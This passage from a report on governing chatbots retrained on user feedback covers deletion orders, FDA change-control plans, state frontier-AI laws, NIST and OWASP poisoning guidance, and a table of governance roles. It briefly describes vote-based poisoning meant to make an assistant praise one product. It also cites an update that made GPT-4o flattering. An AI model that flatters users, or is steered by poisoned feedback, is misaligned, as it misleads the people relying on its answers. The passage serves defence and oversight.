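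Deletion orders could be especially disruptive when a company builds each version on the last. Suppose the shop trained version 12 on unlawfully kept chats, then trained it further to make versions 13 and 14. Deleting only version 12 would leave the influence of the chats in the other two. If a provenance record showed that version 11 wasn't trained on the chats, the shop could start again from there. Otherwise, it might have to go back to the original pre-trained model. However, the FTC's cases involved much smaller models and ended in settlements, so they don't show that a court would order the destruction of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

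### Approving changes in advance

Medical regulation offers a better approach to routine retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI-based device submit a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will gather data, retrain, test and release each update, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without applying again. Congress wrote this option into law in 2022, and the FDA published detailed guidance in December 2024.

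For example, a company might sell software that finds fractures on X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new hospitals, as long as every new version found at least 95% of the fractures in a separate set of test images. If a version fell short, the old one would stay in use.

Such a threshold is weaker if the company can keep trying. Suppose each slightly inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 of them, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

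1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

A good plan limits the number of attempts or requires fresh test images. A company with a five-hour cycle would get through 20 versions in about four days.

The shop could write a similar plan, stating which votes it will train on, how much they can count and which results will block a release. The AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance is based on much the same idea. But the shop can't establish whether an answer was helpful as firmly as a doctor can usually establish whether a bone was broken. The shop would also be approving its own plan, without the check the FDA makes before a device goes on sale.

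State laws on frontier AI barely address feedback loops. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, are mainly meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Neither law regulates user votes on responses, human review or how heavily users' reactions count in training.

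SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. A major retraining could qualify, but an update like the one that made GPT-4o flattering probably would not. The law's whistleblower protections centre on catastrophic dangers and breaches of the law itself, so they might not cover a tester who thought a new version was too flattering.

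### Standards for poisoning and management

Voluntary standards give more practical help against attacks. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy that sorts attacks on machine learning by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. The shop could use these headings to describe someone who wants its assistant to praise one kettle. This person attacks during training, wants to change the answers on one subject, doesn't know the reward formula, and can vote.

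One of the taxonomy's categories covers attackers who can alter training examples but not their labels. A hostile voter fully controls the label but can influence the text only indirectly. Defences that look for suspicious text may miss this attack because the company's own model wrote the answer.

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking suppliers and recording changes to datasets. It also suggests storing information from users in a searchable database, so that a company can correct it without retraining the model. If customers report that the shop's returns address has changed, staff can confirm this and update the help page that the assistant looks up. They can undo a mistake within minutes. This works less well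 for tone or judgement, which are harder to look up.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. A company that wants a certificate has to assign responsibilities, assess risks and audit its own work, and the standard's list of controls includes data quality, data provenance and logs. An auditor certifies the management system rather than individual models. A certified company could still make and properly document a mistake such as overruling its testers, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update. A certificate by itself also does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act.

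### Who decides what

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to set out in writing the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The shop has no such duty for its refund assistant, but it would have trouble answering a complaint if nobody knew who had raised the weight on votes. It should also keep some roles separate, because someone whose bonus depends on customer satisfaction has a reason to give votes more weight, and the team that trained a model has a reason to want it released.

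The table shows one way to divide the work. The AI Act's articles would apply only if the shop provided a high-risk system, such as the ranking assistant.

| Decision | Owner | Evidence required | Rule that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to keep | Privacy lead, after consulting security | A purpose and end date for each store, and a test showing that deletion works | GDPR; AI Act Articles 12, 18 and 19 |
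| Who reads it | Head of human review | A clear notice to customers, the filter's error rate on real chats, and a log of who opened them | GDPR duty to inform, as interpreted in *EDPS v SRB* |
| Signal weights | Head of training, with approval from someone who has no satisfaction target | A comparison of versions that differ only in the weight, including accuracy and flattery | No specific rule for ordinary chatbots; AI Act Articles 10 and 15 |
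| Release | A manager outside the training team who can refuse | Results against limits set beforehand, testers' written objections, and the outcome of a small trial | AI Act Articles 9 and 43; an authorised change plan for medical devices; SB 53 for frontier models |
| Rollback | The engineer on duty, with a management review the next day | A working earlier version with its settings, and a list of versions that learned from the bad data | AI Act Article 20; any deletion order from a regulator |
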